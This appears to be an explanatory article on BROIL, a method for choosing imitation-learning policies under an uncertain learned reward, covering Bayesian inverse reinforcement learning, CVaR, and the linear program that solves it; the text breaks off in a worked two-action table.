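# Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning: choosing a policy when the learned reward is uncertain

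## The problem: many reward functions fit the same demonstrations

Imitation learning trains an agent from demonstrations of a task, so nobody has to write the objective by hand. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and then plans for that reward. But many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and they can score actions very differently in situations the demonstrator never met. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduces BROIL, a method that keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and picks the behavior that balances average performance over that distribution against performance under the reward functions for which the behavior does worst.

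A robot's owner has shown it how to cross a room to the door, always over white floor. The robot then starts in a corner from which the shortest route crosses red tiles. The tiles may be ordinary floor, or they may mark something the owner wants nobody to step on, and the demonstrations fit both possibilities. With BROIL, the robot would compare routes under many candidate penalties for red, each weighted by how well it fits the demonstrations. Its route would depend on a setting the user chooses. If only the average counts, the robot takes the shortcut as long as red is probably harmless. If the bad cases count most, and performance is measured as the robot's margin over the demonstrator, it goes around.

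The right amount of caution depends on the situation. In the BROIL paper, Brown and colleagues say that a car should slow down or change lanes when it detects an unfamiliar object in the road, whereas a vacuuming robot can carry on when it meets an unfamiliar floor pattern.

### Decision processes, occupancy and return

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution p₀ over starting states. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has everything except r. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return ρ(π, r) is the average discounted sum of rewards it collects.

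BROIL rests on a way of writing the return that separates what the agent does from what it is worth. The occupancy of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s:

u(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Occupancy depends on the policy and on the environment's dynamics, and the reward does not enter into it. Stack the occupancies and the rewards into two vectors of the same length and the return is their product:

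ρ(π, r) = uᵀr

Rewards in different states usually depend on shared features, such as the color of a tile, so most of this literature writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = Φw. Each row of the matrix Φ describes one state and action, and the weight vector w sets how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The return becomes μᵀw, where μ = Φᵀu holds the policy's expected feature counts. The features can be complicated functions of the state, including the output of a neural network, so this form is less restrictive than it seems.

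In the robot example, ignoring discounting, a path's feature counts are the numbers of white and red tiles it crosses. The shortcut crosses two white and two red tiles, so its feature counts are (2, 2). The detour crosses eight white tiles, so its counts are (8, 0). If every tile has a reward of −1, the returns are −4 for the shortcut and −8 for the detour. If the reward for a red tile is −11 instead, the returns are −24 and −8. The second pair of returns uses the same feature counts and requires no new planning, so checking one policy against thousands of reward functions takes little computation.

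### From demonstrations to a reward posterior

No number of demonstrations can determine the reward completely. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, including degenerate ones like this. Having only a few demonstrations adds further uncertainty. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this uncertainty and the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited demonstrations as two separate reasons to distrust a single estimate.

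In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this by asking for a distribution over rewards. Their method starts from a prior, which says how plausible each reward function was beforehand, and updates it with a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward would act. Later authors write the model as a softmax. For a set D of demonstrated state–action pairs, the likelihood of a reward function R is

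P(D | R) = ∏ exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

with the product over all pairs (s, a) in D and the sum over all actions b available in s. Q(s, a) is the optimal Q-value under R: the return from taking a in s and acting optimally ever after. The parameter β expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows mistakes become rare. With β = 10, the value in the BROIL experiments, a demonstrator facing two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.1 picks the better one about 73 percent of the time; with a gap of 0.5 the figure is above 99 percent.

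A reward function gains probability when the demonstrated actions score higher under it than the alternative actions. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and normalizing gives the reward posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. The demonstrations need not be complete runs, since the likelihood treats each state–action pair separately.

The normalizing constant is hard to compute, but Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling doesn't need it. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward vector and finds its optimal policy. It then proposes a neighboring reward vector and, if the current policy is not optimal for it, updates the policy with a few steps of planning. It moves to the proposal with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities, and the normalizing constant cancels in that ratio. After enough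 steps, the sampler visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. The BROIL version proposes small Gaussian steps and keeps the weight vector at length 1, which removes the arbitrary scale. It discards the first 500 samples and then keeps every fifth. Each sample it keeps is a reward hypothesis, one candidate for the true reward, and each of the N hypotheses gets probability 1/N.

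All of this is affordable only while planning is cheap, because every proposal needs optimal Q-values. In a video game, a single set of those can take hours of training. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, got round the obstacle by changing the data. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from trajectories that someone has ranked, and its likelihood asks only whether a reward function ranks them the same way:

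P(rankings | w) = ∏ exp(β wᵀΦⱼ) / ( exp(β wᵀΦᵢ) + exp(β wᵀΦⱼ) )

The product runs over the pairs in which trajectory j ranks above trajectory i, and Φⱼ is the sum of the features along trajectory j. Computing it doesn't require solving the decision process, or even having access to it. The features come from a neural network trained, before sampling starts, on the ranked demonstrations and on side tasks such as predicting the next frame or inferring which action led from one frame to the next. The network's last layer then becomes w, and the layers below it stay fixed, so each sum Φⱼ is computed only once. With 66 ranked pairs from an Atari game, the sampler produced 100,000 reward hypotheses in about five minutes on a laptop. A single sample by standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics card.

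On small gridworlds, where both methods can run, standard Bayesian IRL did clearly better than the faster Bayesian REX when given more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings. Bayesian REX did better whenever the demonstrations were ranked and suboptimal.

A later method by Bajgar and colleagues fits a distribution over optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it. This avoids repeated planning and lets the method learn from the raw pixels of two Atari games using ordinary demonstrations. On 100 random gridworlds, its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in 90 percent of states, compared with only 52 percent for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. This calibration is important for methods like BROIL, which take the posterior as given and cannot correct one that is too narrow.

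### Acting on the mean, the most probable or the worst reward

A posterior over reward functions does not by itself determine which policy to choose. Suppose the robot has ten equally likely reward hypotheses. White tiles have a reward of -1 in all of them, but the reward for red tiles varies.

| Hypotheses | Cost of a red tile | Return of the shortcut | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −4 | −8 |
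| 1 | 2 | −6 | −8 |
| 1 | 5 | −12 | −8 |
| 1 | 11 | −24 | −8 |

The simplest policy to compute is the one that is optimal for the mean reward. Red has a mean reward of −2.5, so this policy takes the shortcut, with a return of −7. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning once for the mean reward maximizes expected return and so minimizes the expected loss relative to the optimal policy. This holds because return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward.

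The weakness of averaging over the posterior is that a policy can have a high mean return and still do very badly under some of the plausible reward functions. On the Atari game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues used the Bayesian REX posterior to score a policy that never acts. The emulator lets such a game run for 99,994 steps, and they suspected that the learned rewards gave a small reward for every step survived. The idle policy's mean predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four policies taken from a reinforcement learner's training on the true score, but its real score was zero. Its fifth-percentile return under the posterior was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy. Maximizing the mean reward did not rule out an idle policy, although the agent they trained that way did not become idle and averaged about 5,500 points, four times the best demonstration.

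In 2011, Choi and Kim raised a different objection to using the mean reward. They built a chain of five states in which the right action is always to move toward the far end, gave the learner the optimal action in every state, and even centered the prior on the true reward. The mean reward still led to a policy that contradicted the demonstration in the first state, because the average includes many rewards under which the demonstrator would have been wrong. The most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) gave the correct policy. This does not refute the theorem, because going against a demonstration can be the better choice if β allows for substantial demonstrator error. The disagreement is partly about how far to trust the demonstrator.

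Choosing the most probable reward is also problematic, because a posterior over rewards often has several separate peaks, and the highest may contain little of the total probability. Like the mean, this choice discards the uncertainty. In the robot's case, it means assuming a cost of 1 and taking the shortcut, ignoring the other three hypotheses. Experiments don't clearly favor either method. When Brown and colleagues trained agents on both rewards across five Atari games, the most probable reward did slightly better on two and the mean did better on three, including a wide lead on the racing game Enduro (488 points to 135).

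The cautious alternative is to plan for the worst reward. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set imitation up as a game, and a year later Syed, Bowling and Schapire, in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, turned the problem into a linear program, usually called LPAL. An adversary picks the weights w that make the learner look worst relative to the demonstrator, and the learner picks the policy that maximizes

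min over w of (μ − μ_E)ᵀw

where μ_E holds the demonstrator's feature counts. The attraction is a guarantee. Copying the demonstrator exactly scores zero whatever w is, so the best policy never scores below zero and does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the set. If the learner knows beforehand which features are good, it may do substantially better.

Without that knowledge, a learner that seeks the guarantee can end up only imitating the demonstrator. In an appendix to the BROIL paper, Brown and colleagues analyze the case where weights may take either sign and their absolute values sum to at most 1. The adversary puts all the weight on the one feature where learner and demonstrator differ most, so the learner's best reply is to match the demonstrator's counts as closely as it can. The adversary may also pick a reward that the demonstrations flatly contradict, because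 the evidence doesn't constrain its choice. A robot that plans this way would always avoid red floor, because red could conceivably be lava. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, had met the same problem when they tried to bound how far a policy could fall short of the best one. The worst-case bound was typically very loose because it had to cover adversarial rewards that were highly unlikely.

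### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Finance has long had measures for the ground between the average and the worst case. Let X be a policy's return when the reward is a random draw from the posterior, with higher values better. The value at risk at tail level α is the largest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR[X] = sup{ x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α }

Typical values of α range from 0.9 to 1, but this example uses 0.8 because it is easier to follow with only ten hypotheses. The shortcut returns −6 or better under eight of the ten hypotheses, so its value at risk is −6. Brown and Niekum used value at risk for the bounds they tested on driving policies in 2018. They chose it because it is more conservative than the mean and more stable than the worst case.

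Value at risk has serious defects as a measure for choosing a policy, as opposed to grading one. It ranks the shortcut, at −6, above the detour, at −8, even though the shortcut is much worse under two of the ten hypotheses. If the −24 in the table were −240, the shortcut's value at risk would still be −6. Because value at risk doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are, it is a poor guide where rare outcomes are catastrophic.

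It is also hard to optimize. The BROIL paper cites Delage and Mannor (2010), *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, for the result that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Special cases such as Gaussian rewards are tractable, but a reward distribution represented by MCMC samples doesn't have that kind of structure.

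Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs both defects. It is the average return within the tail, which for a continuous distribution is

CVaR[X] = E[ X | X ≤ VaR[X] ]

With a finite set of hypotheses this definition goes wrong. In the robot's example three returns lie at or below −6, and their average is −14, but three hypotheses out of ten are more than the worst fifth. The remedy is a second definition, from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, a paper on managing portfolios of financial instruments:

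CVaR[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) )

where (y)₊ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, show where it comes from. Set σ equal to the value at risk. The tail average is then σ minus the average shortfall below σ within the tail. That conditional average equals the expected shortfall over the whole distribution divided by the probability of being in the tail, which for a continuous distribution is 1 − α. The maximization over σ finds the right threshold by itself. Raising σ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes away P(X < σ)/(1 − α) times as much in the second, so the expression stops rising once a share 1 − α of the probability lies below σ.

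For the shortcut, α = 0.8 makes the divisor 0.2. Trying each of the returns as σ gives:

- σ = −24: no return falls short, and the value is −24.
- σ = −12: the one shortfall is 12, with probability 0.1, and −12 − 1.2/0.2 = −18.
- σ = −6: the shortfalls are 18 and 6, and −6 − 2.4/0.2 = −18.
- σ = −4: the shortfalls are 20, 8 and 2, and −4 − 3.0/0.2 = −19.

The shortcut's CVaR is this maximum, −18, which is the average of the two worst returns. Any σ between −12 and −6 attains it. The detour's CVaR is higher, at −8, so the robot takes the detour. If the worst return were −240 instead of −24, the shortcut's CVaR would drop to −126.

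Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, studied distributions built from scenarios and finite samples, like the reward posterior samples that MCMC produces. They stress that CVaR is coherent, which means, among other things, that the CVaR of two combined risks is never greater than the sum of their separate CVaRs. Value at risk can violate this condition. They also stress that linear programming can handle CVaR at large scale, and BROIL's objective, a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR, depends on this.

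The benefit of optimizing for the worst plausible rewards varies with the problem. Bajgar and colleagues compared maximizing mean return with maximizing CVaR, here the average return over the worst tenth of rewards, on 100 random gridworlds where five short demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy under the true reward scores 100. Using a reference MCMC posterior, the policy that maximized CVaR raised it from 59.9 to 62.1 but lowered posterior mean return by about four points. The CVaR gain is modest at best, since the standard errors on those figures are two to three points. Under the true reward, the two policies scored about the same, at 75.8 and 75.4. However, random gridworlds contain nothing like Beam Rider's idle policy, and the argument for CVaR is strongest when a policy with a high mean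 return does very badly under the worst rewards.

### Uncertainty about the goal and chance in the environment

Risk in reinforcement learning usually means aleatoric risk, which comes from chance in the environment. A robot on a slippery floor may skid onto the red tiles one time in ten, even if it knows the exact penalty for red tiles, and more demonstrations do not reduce that risk. Epistemic risk here comes from not knowing the true reward, and better evidence can reduce it. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the percentile criterion, another name for optimizing value at risk, as aversion to epistemic uncertainty, though in that paper the uncertainty is about the parameters of a decision process estimated from data.

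BROIL's CVaR covers only epistemic risk, which comes from uncertainty about the reward function. The product uᵀr is a policy's expected return under one reward function, so it already averages over random outcomes. CVaR is then computed over the posterior distribution of reward functions. If the posterior shrank to a single reward function, CVaR would equal the expected return, and BROIL would rate a steady policy and a wildly erratic one equally if they had the same average return. Earlier work on risk-sensitive imitation dealt with aleatoric risk, which comes from randomness in the outcomes. It assumed a cautious demonstrator and tried to reproduce that caution. Javed and colleagues see no clear way to extend those methods to uncertainty about the reward.

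In the Atari game Breakout, the risk was plainly epistemic. The best demonstration that Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX scored 32 points. An agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but its fifth-percentile return under the posterior was −370, probably because no demonstration had ever hit the upper layers of bricks and the rankings did not rule out that hitting them was bad. They then added a trajectory from this agent, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from a policy that never releases the ball, ranked below them. After a second round of inference, the fifth-percentile return of the same policy in the same game was 289.

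## The objective and its exact solution by linear programming

BROIL scores a policy by a weighted sum of its average performance over the reward distribution and its average performance in the tail:

maximize over π: λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

Here R is a random draw from the reward distribution, and ψ(π, R) measures how well policy π does if R is the true reward. The user chooses the tail level α, which determines how many of the worst hypotheses enter the CVaR, and the risk-sensitivity parameter λ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight on the mean. At λ = 1 the best policy is the one for the mean reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method, and at λ = 0 it is the one that maximizes the CVaR alone.

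Brown and colleagues keep the mean in the objective even for dangerous tasks, because a policy optimized only for improbable disasters can become useless. Their example is a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. For the robot, the shortcut has a mean return of −7 and a CVaR of −18 at α = 0.8, while the detour has −8 for both. The shortcut therefore scores 11λ − 18, which exceeds the detour's −8 only if λ is above 10/11. The robot would step on red only if the user put more than ten times as much weight on the mean as on the CVaR.

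When performance means return and the posterior is correct, a policy's BROIL score is also a lower bound on its expected true return. Given the demonstrations, the true reward is a draw from the posterior, so the policy's mean return over the posterior equals its expected true return. CVaR never exceeds the mean, so the BROIL score cannot exceed it either. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) proved a similar result for uncertain transition probabilities in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, and the same reasoning applies to rewards. The argument fails if the prior or the model of the demonstrator is wrong, and two of the conference reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues identified such misspecification as the open question about the method.

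### Return, or margin over the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues propose two choices for ψ. The robust objective uses the policy's own return:

ψ(π, R) = ρ(π, R)

The baseline regret objective subtracts the return of the demonstrator's policy π_E under the same reward:

ψ(π, R) = ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R)

Positive regret here means that the policy does better than the demonstrator. This reverses the usual sign convention, in which regret is a shortfall to be kept small.

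The two measures can disagree when the demonstrator's return differs between hypotheses. Suppose the robot is now also unsure about white tiles, it has two equally likely hypotheses, and the owner crossed eight white tiles in the demonstration.

| Hypothesis | Return of the shortcut | Return of the detour | Return of the demonstrator | Margin of the shortcut | Margin of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
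| White costs 1, red costs 5 | −12 | −8 | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| White costs 5, red costs 6 | −22 | −40 | −40 | +18 | 0 |

If only the worse hypothesis counts, the robust objective favors the shortcut, at −22 against −40 for the detour, because the risk is that all floor carries a high penalty and the shortcut crosses less of it. The baseline regret objective favors the detour, at 0 against −4 for the shortcut. A high penalty on white floor would have lowered the demonstrator's return just as much, so it no longer counts as a risk. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white.

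Brown and colleagues cite work in reinforcement learning that found regret to be the more appropriate target when a good baseline policy is available. The baseline needs to be good because a policy that copies a careless demonstrator has a margin of zero under every hypothesis, however badly both perform. If the reward distribution comes from a prior, with no demonstrations, only the robust objective can be used.

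The baseline regret objective needs the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis, but usually only a handful of trajectories exist, too few to estimate how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The return depends only on feature counts, though, and there are often far fewer features than state–action pairs. So Brown and colleagues average the discounted features along the m demonstrated trajectories:

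μ̂_E = (1/m) Σ_τ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

where φ(s, a) is the feature vector of a state and action, one row of the matrix Φ. With γ = 0.95, a demonstration that crosses eight white tiles contributes a discounted count of 6.73 for white and 0 for red. A second one that crosses five contributes 4.52 and 0, so the estimate is (5.63, 0). The demonstrator's return under a hypothesis with weights wᵢ is then wᵢᵀμ̂_E.

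In the BROIL experiments every weight vector has length 1, so if μ̂_E is off by a vector of length e, the margin under any hypothesis is off by at most e, and so is the CVaR. The estimate can also be systematically wrong. It represents the demonstrator's performance on the robot's task only if the demonstrations start from the same distribution of states as the robot. In the robot example they don't, because the owner never started from that corner.

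### Planning as a linear program

A linear program maximizes a linear function of some variables subject to linear equalities and inequalities, and standard software solves such programs in polynomial time. Planning can be written as a linear program if the variables are the occupancies u, because the return is then the linear function uᵀr. The policy's action probabilities would not work as variables, because the chance of reaching a state depends on the product of the probabilities of all the actions on the way there. The program also needs constraints that specify which vectors u are the occupancies of some policy.

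They are the nonnegative vectors that satisfy one flow constraint for each state s′:

Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′) u(s, a)

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s′. The right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. The constraint follows from separating the first time step from the others. At step 0, the probability of being in s′ is p₀(s′). At step t + 1, it is the probability of each state-action pair (s, a) at step t times P(s, a, s′), summed over all pairs. Multiplying by γᵗ⁺¹ and summing over t gives the second term on the right. Adding the constraints over all states shows that the occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95.

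Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out why nothing gets lost in this change of variables. Every policy, even one that remembers the whole history, has occupancies that satisfy the constraints. Conversely, every nonnegative solution comes from a policy that looks only at the current state. Planning for a single reward r therefore becomes

maximize rᵀu subject to the flow constraints and u ≥ 0

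This program is much older than BROIL, and LPAL uses the same constraints. BROIL changes what goes into the objective.

### Adding the tail

Let the reward distribution consist of N hypotheses with reward vectors rᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, usually 1/N each. The performance of a policy with occupancies u under hypothesis i is

ψᵢ(u) = rᵢᵀu − bᵢ

where bᵢ is 0 for the robust objective and wᵢᵀμ̂_E for the baseline regret objective. Either way it is linear in u, apart from a constant. Putting the second definition of CVaR into the BROIL objective gives

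maximize over u and σ: λ Σᵢ pᵢ ψᵢ(u) + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ (σ − ψᵢ(u))₊ ]

CVaR is already a maximum over the threshold σ, so σ and u can be found in a single maximization. Rockafellar and Uryasev had shown that the same optimization also yields the value at risk.

The positive part (·)₊ is the only piece that isn't linear. To remove it, give each hypothesis a slack variable zᵢ, which stands for the amount by which performance under that hypothesis falls short of σ, and require

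zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ(u) and zᵢ ≥ 0

Larger slacks lower the objective, so at the optimum each zᵢ that matters takes the smallest value the two inequalities allow, which is exactly (σ − ψᵢ(u))₊. The complete program is

maximize λ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢᵀu + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ ]

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢᵀu + bᵢ for each hypothesis i,
- the flow constraint for each state,
- u ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0, with σ free to take any sign.

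The first term omits the demonstrator's mean return because it is the same for every policy. The demonstrator's return still appears in the constraints, where it differs between hypotheses. At λ = 1, the constraints on z no longer affect the objective, so the robust and baseline regret objectives have the same solutions.

Many solvers expect a minimization. Flipping the signs gives

minimize −λ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢᵀu − (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ ]

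In their appendix, Brown and colleagues put a plus sign before the slack term inside the bracket. This must be a typo, because the slacks could then grow without limit and the program would have no finite optimum.

The slack variables also distinguish BROIL from worst-case planning. With finitely many candidate rewards, Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case problem is a linear program that maximizes a number t that the return must reach under every candidate. BROIL at λ = 0 replaces t with σ and lets performance fall short of σ under some hypotheses, with a penalty of pᵢ/(1 − α) per unit of shortfall under hypothesis i. With 2,000 equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.95, the penalty is 0.01, so raising σ increases the objective as long as fewer than 100 hypotheses (5 percent) fall short. If 1 − α is smaller than 1/N for N equally likely hypotheses, the penalty exceeds 1. Any shortfall then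 lowers the objective by more than the higher σ raises it, and BROIL reduces to the worst-case program.

Brown and colleagues point out that any convex risk measure, such as the entropic risk, could replace CVaR. The program would then be convex instead of linear, but still tractable.

### From occupancies back to a policy

Once a solver has found the best occupancies, dividing by the total for each state gives the policy:

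π(s, a) = u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b)

An example from Grand-Clément's notes is small enough to work through by hand. There is one state with two actions. Under the first hypothesis action 1 pays 1 at every step and action 2 pays nothing, and under the second it is the reverse. Let γ = 0.95, let the hypotheses be equally likely, and take α = 0.9. The single flow constraint is u₁ + u₂ = 20. Performance is u₁ under the first hypothesis and u₂ under the second, so the mean is 10 for every policy and only the tail distinguishes them. The tail term is

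σ − 5(z₁ + z₂), with z₁ ≥ σ − u₁ and z₂ ≥ σ − u₂

Always taking action 1 gives occupancies u = (20, 0), for which the best σ is 0 and the objective value is 0. Occupancies of (12, 8) allow σ = 8. The maximum is at (10, 10), where σ = 10 and both slacks are zero. Normalizing these occupancies gives a policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step.

With a single known reward, the policy never needs to randomize. The feasible occupancies form a polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner. The CVaR term makes the objective nonlinear, so the best point may lie between corners. BROIL policies are therefore often random in some states. This hedges between reward hypotheses, but it may be unwelcome where people have to explain or reproduce what the system did.

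The coin toss is the best policy only because the agent never sees a reward. Grand-Clément notes that if it did, it could try an action once, learn which hypothesis holds, and take the rewarded action from then on. This would raise its expected return from 10 to 19.5. An agent that learns from demonstrations normally sees no rewards while it acts, so its history contains no new information about the reward, and a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as one that also uses the history.

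The solution also depends on where the agent starts. Ordinary planning yields a policy that is optimal from every state at once, whereas a policy that hedges has to balance its returns over the whole task. Another of Grand-Clément's examples, reduced to two hypotheses and a single step, shows how this matters. In state X, the better action gives a reward of 1 under hypothesis A and 0 under hypothesis B. In state Y, a safe action gives 0 under both, and a gamble gives −1 under A and +1 under B. To maximize its worst-case expected return, an agent that always starts in Y should take the safe action. An agent with the same goal that starts in X or Y with equal probability should gamble half the time in Y, because the gamble gives a positive reward under B, where X gives none. Its expected return is then 0.25 under both hypotheses, compared with a worst case of 0 if it always takes the safe action.

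A BROIL policy is optimal for one starting distribution and should be recomputed for a robot that starts somewhere else. In states that the solution never visits, the formula for the policy divides zero by zero, so the linear program doesn't determine an action. Grand-Clément fills these gaps with uniformly random actions, which is harmless in theory but risky on a real robot, which may reach states that the model rules out. Giving every state some starting probability avoids the gaps, but the policy is then optimized partly for starts that may never happen.

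### Why uncertain transitions are harder

In the program the rewards appear only as coefficients of u, and the flow constraints contain only transition probabilities. All N hypotheses therefore share one set of occupancies. Suppose instead that the robot knows the reward but has N candidate models of how slippery the floor is. The same policy now leads to different states under each model, so each model needs its own occupancies u⁽ⁱ⁾ and its own flow constraints. All N sets must also come from one policy:

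u⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a) = π(s, a) · Σ_b u⁽ⁱ⁾(s, b) for every i, s and a

This condition multiplies unknowns by unknowns, and the program stops being linear.

Lobo and colleagues studied this version of the problem with the same mixture of mean and CVaR (their λ is the weight on the CVaR, while BROIL's is the weight on the mean) and showed that it is NP-hard. Their exact method keeps a separate set of occupancies for each model and ties the sets together with yes-or-no variables for the actions. It finds the best policy only among deterministic ones, and they acknowledge that it does not scale beyond small problems. Memory can be useful here too, because the transitions observed along the way reveal something about the dynamics. Their example is a chemotherapy patient whose condition during treatment shows how well the drug works for that patient.

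Optimizing a policy under uncertain transitions is hard even without CVaR. Maximizing a policy's average return under two transition models is NP-hard, as Grand-Clément reports, whereas averaging over two reward functions is ordinary planning for the mean reward. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) attributes the main difficulty to the combinatorial nature of the policies, whatever the risk measure. Value at risk is NP-hard to optimize even when only the rewards are uncertain, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). BROIL therefore needs both a return that is linear in u and a convex risk measure.

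Researchers who work on uncertain transitions usually make the problem tractable by assuming rectangularity, which means that the worst-case transition probabilities in each state can be chosen independently of those in other states. BROIL does not need this assumption, which is an advantage for learned rewards because hypotheses about rewards link states through their features. For example, if red is dangerous in one corner of the room, it is also dangerous in the other, and a rectangular model would lose that information. Extending BROIL to handle uncertain rewards and transitions together would be harder. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general when the reward may depend on the next state.

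### Size and running time

For S states, A actions and N hypotheses, the program has SA + N + 1 variables (SA occupancies, N slacks and the threshold σ) and S + N constraints, not counting the sign restrictions. For example, a 60-by-60 grid has 3,600 states, so with four moves in each state and 2,000 hypotheses, the program has 16,401 variables and 5,600 constraints.

The flow constraints are sparse because each action leads to only a few states. The hypothesis constraints can be dense because each may involve every occupancy, giving up to 28.8 million coefficients in this example. When the reward has only k features, we can eliminate most of these coefficients by adding k variables for the feature counts μ, setting μ = Φᵀu, and replacing rᵢᵀu with wᵢᵀμ. Each hypothesis then contributes k coefficients instead of SA.

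Brown and colleagues solved the program for a 60-by-60 grid in 119 seconds on average, on a laptop, using the standard linear programming routine in SciPy, a free Python library. They also ran two series of tests on a machine-maintenance problem, averaging each running time over 20 trials. In one, they increased the number of states with 200 hypotheses, and in the other, they increased the number of hypotheses with 100 states. They conclude that the method easily handles thousands of states and thousands of reward functions. Each series supports one half of that conclusion, but neither combined a large number of states with a large number of hypotheses. Their published code includes the scripts for all these tests.

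For comparison, the BROIL paper cites a runtime of two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size. That method handled randomness in the environment under a known reward, which is a different problem, so the difference in runtime doesn't show that BROIL is a faster replacement.

The 119 seconds cover only the optimization, after the reward hypotheses have been generated. With the BROIL paper's MCMC settings, generating 2,000 hypotheses requires solving the decision process about 10,500 times. If each solve took one second, sampling would take almost three hours. Bayesian REX avoids most of this computation when ranked trajectories are available, and using a prior from earlier tasks avoids all of it. One reviewer of the BROIL paper suggested testing the program as a pure planning method on large problems with a hand-written reward distribution, which would not require inference.

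The linear program's solution is exact only for the N sampled hypotheses, which only approximate the posterior. At α = 0.99, a value used in the BROIL experiments, the tail contains 20 hypotheses if there are 2,000 samples and two if there are 200. Because the policy is optimized for those particular samples, its CVaR will tend to be somewhat worse on a fresh set, so it is better to judge the policy on fresh samples.

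The method's two most limiting requirements are transition probabilities and a finite list of states, and more samples remove neither. The flow constraints contain the transition probabilities, so these must be known or estimated beforehand, and an estimate introduces uncertainty about transitions that the program cannot handle. Each state also needs its own constraint. A robot arm whose condition takes six numbers to describe has 64 million states if each number is rounded to 20 levels. Another reviewer raised this growth in the number of variables and asked for a version with a parameterized policy. Javed and colleagues took that approach a year later, using policy gradients.

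## How the solution moves between imitation and return-seeking

Solving the linear program for a range of λ gives a family of policies, from the most cautious at λ = 0 to the risk-neutral one at λ = 1. This range runs from imitation to return-seeking only under the baseline regret objective, where the tail measures how much the policy might underperform the demonstrator. Under the robust objective, the demonstrations affect only the posterior, so a cautious policy can behave quite unlike the demonstrator.

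Some methods include an explicit imitation term. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a policy from a fixed log of past behavior. Its parameter, also called λ, sets the balance between pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning, and near 0 the policy copies the log. BROIL has no such term, and its policy imitates when imitation is the safest response to an unknown reward.

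### Two actions and two hypotheses

Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, and two reward hypotheses are equally likely given the demonstrations. Action A returns 10 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, while action B returns 0 and 6. A policy that chooses A with probability x returns 10x under hypothesis 1 and 6(1 − x) under hypothesis 2, with a mean of 3 + 2x. When α is at least 0.5, the tail contains only the worse hypothesis, so the CVaR is the smaller of the two returns.

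| Policy | Return, hypothesis 1 | Return, hypothesis 2 | Mean | CVaR | Mean margin over B | CVaR of margin over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (x = 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
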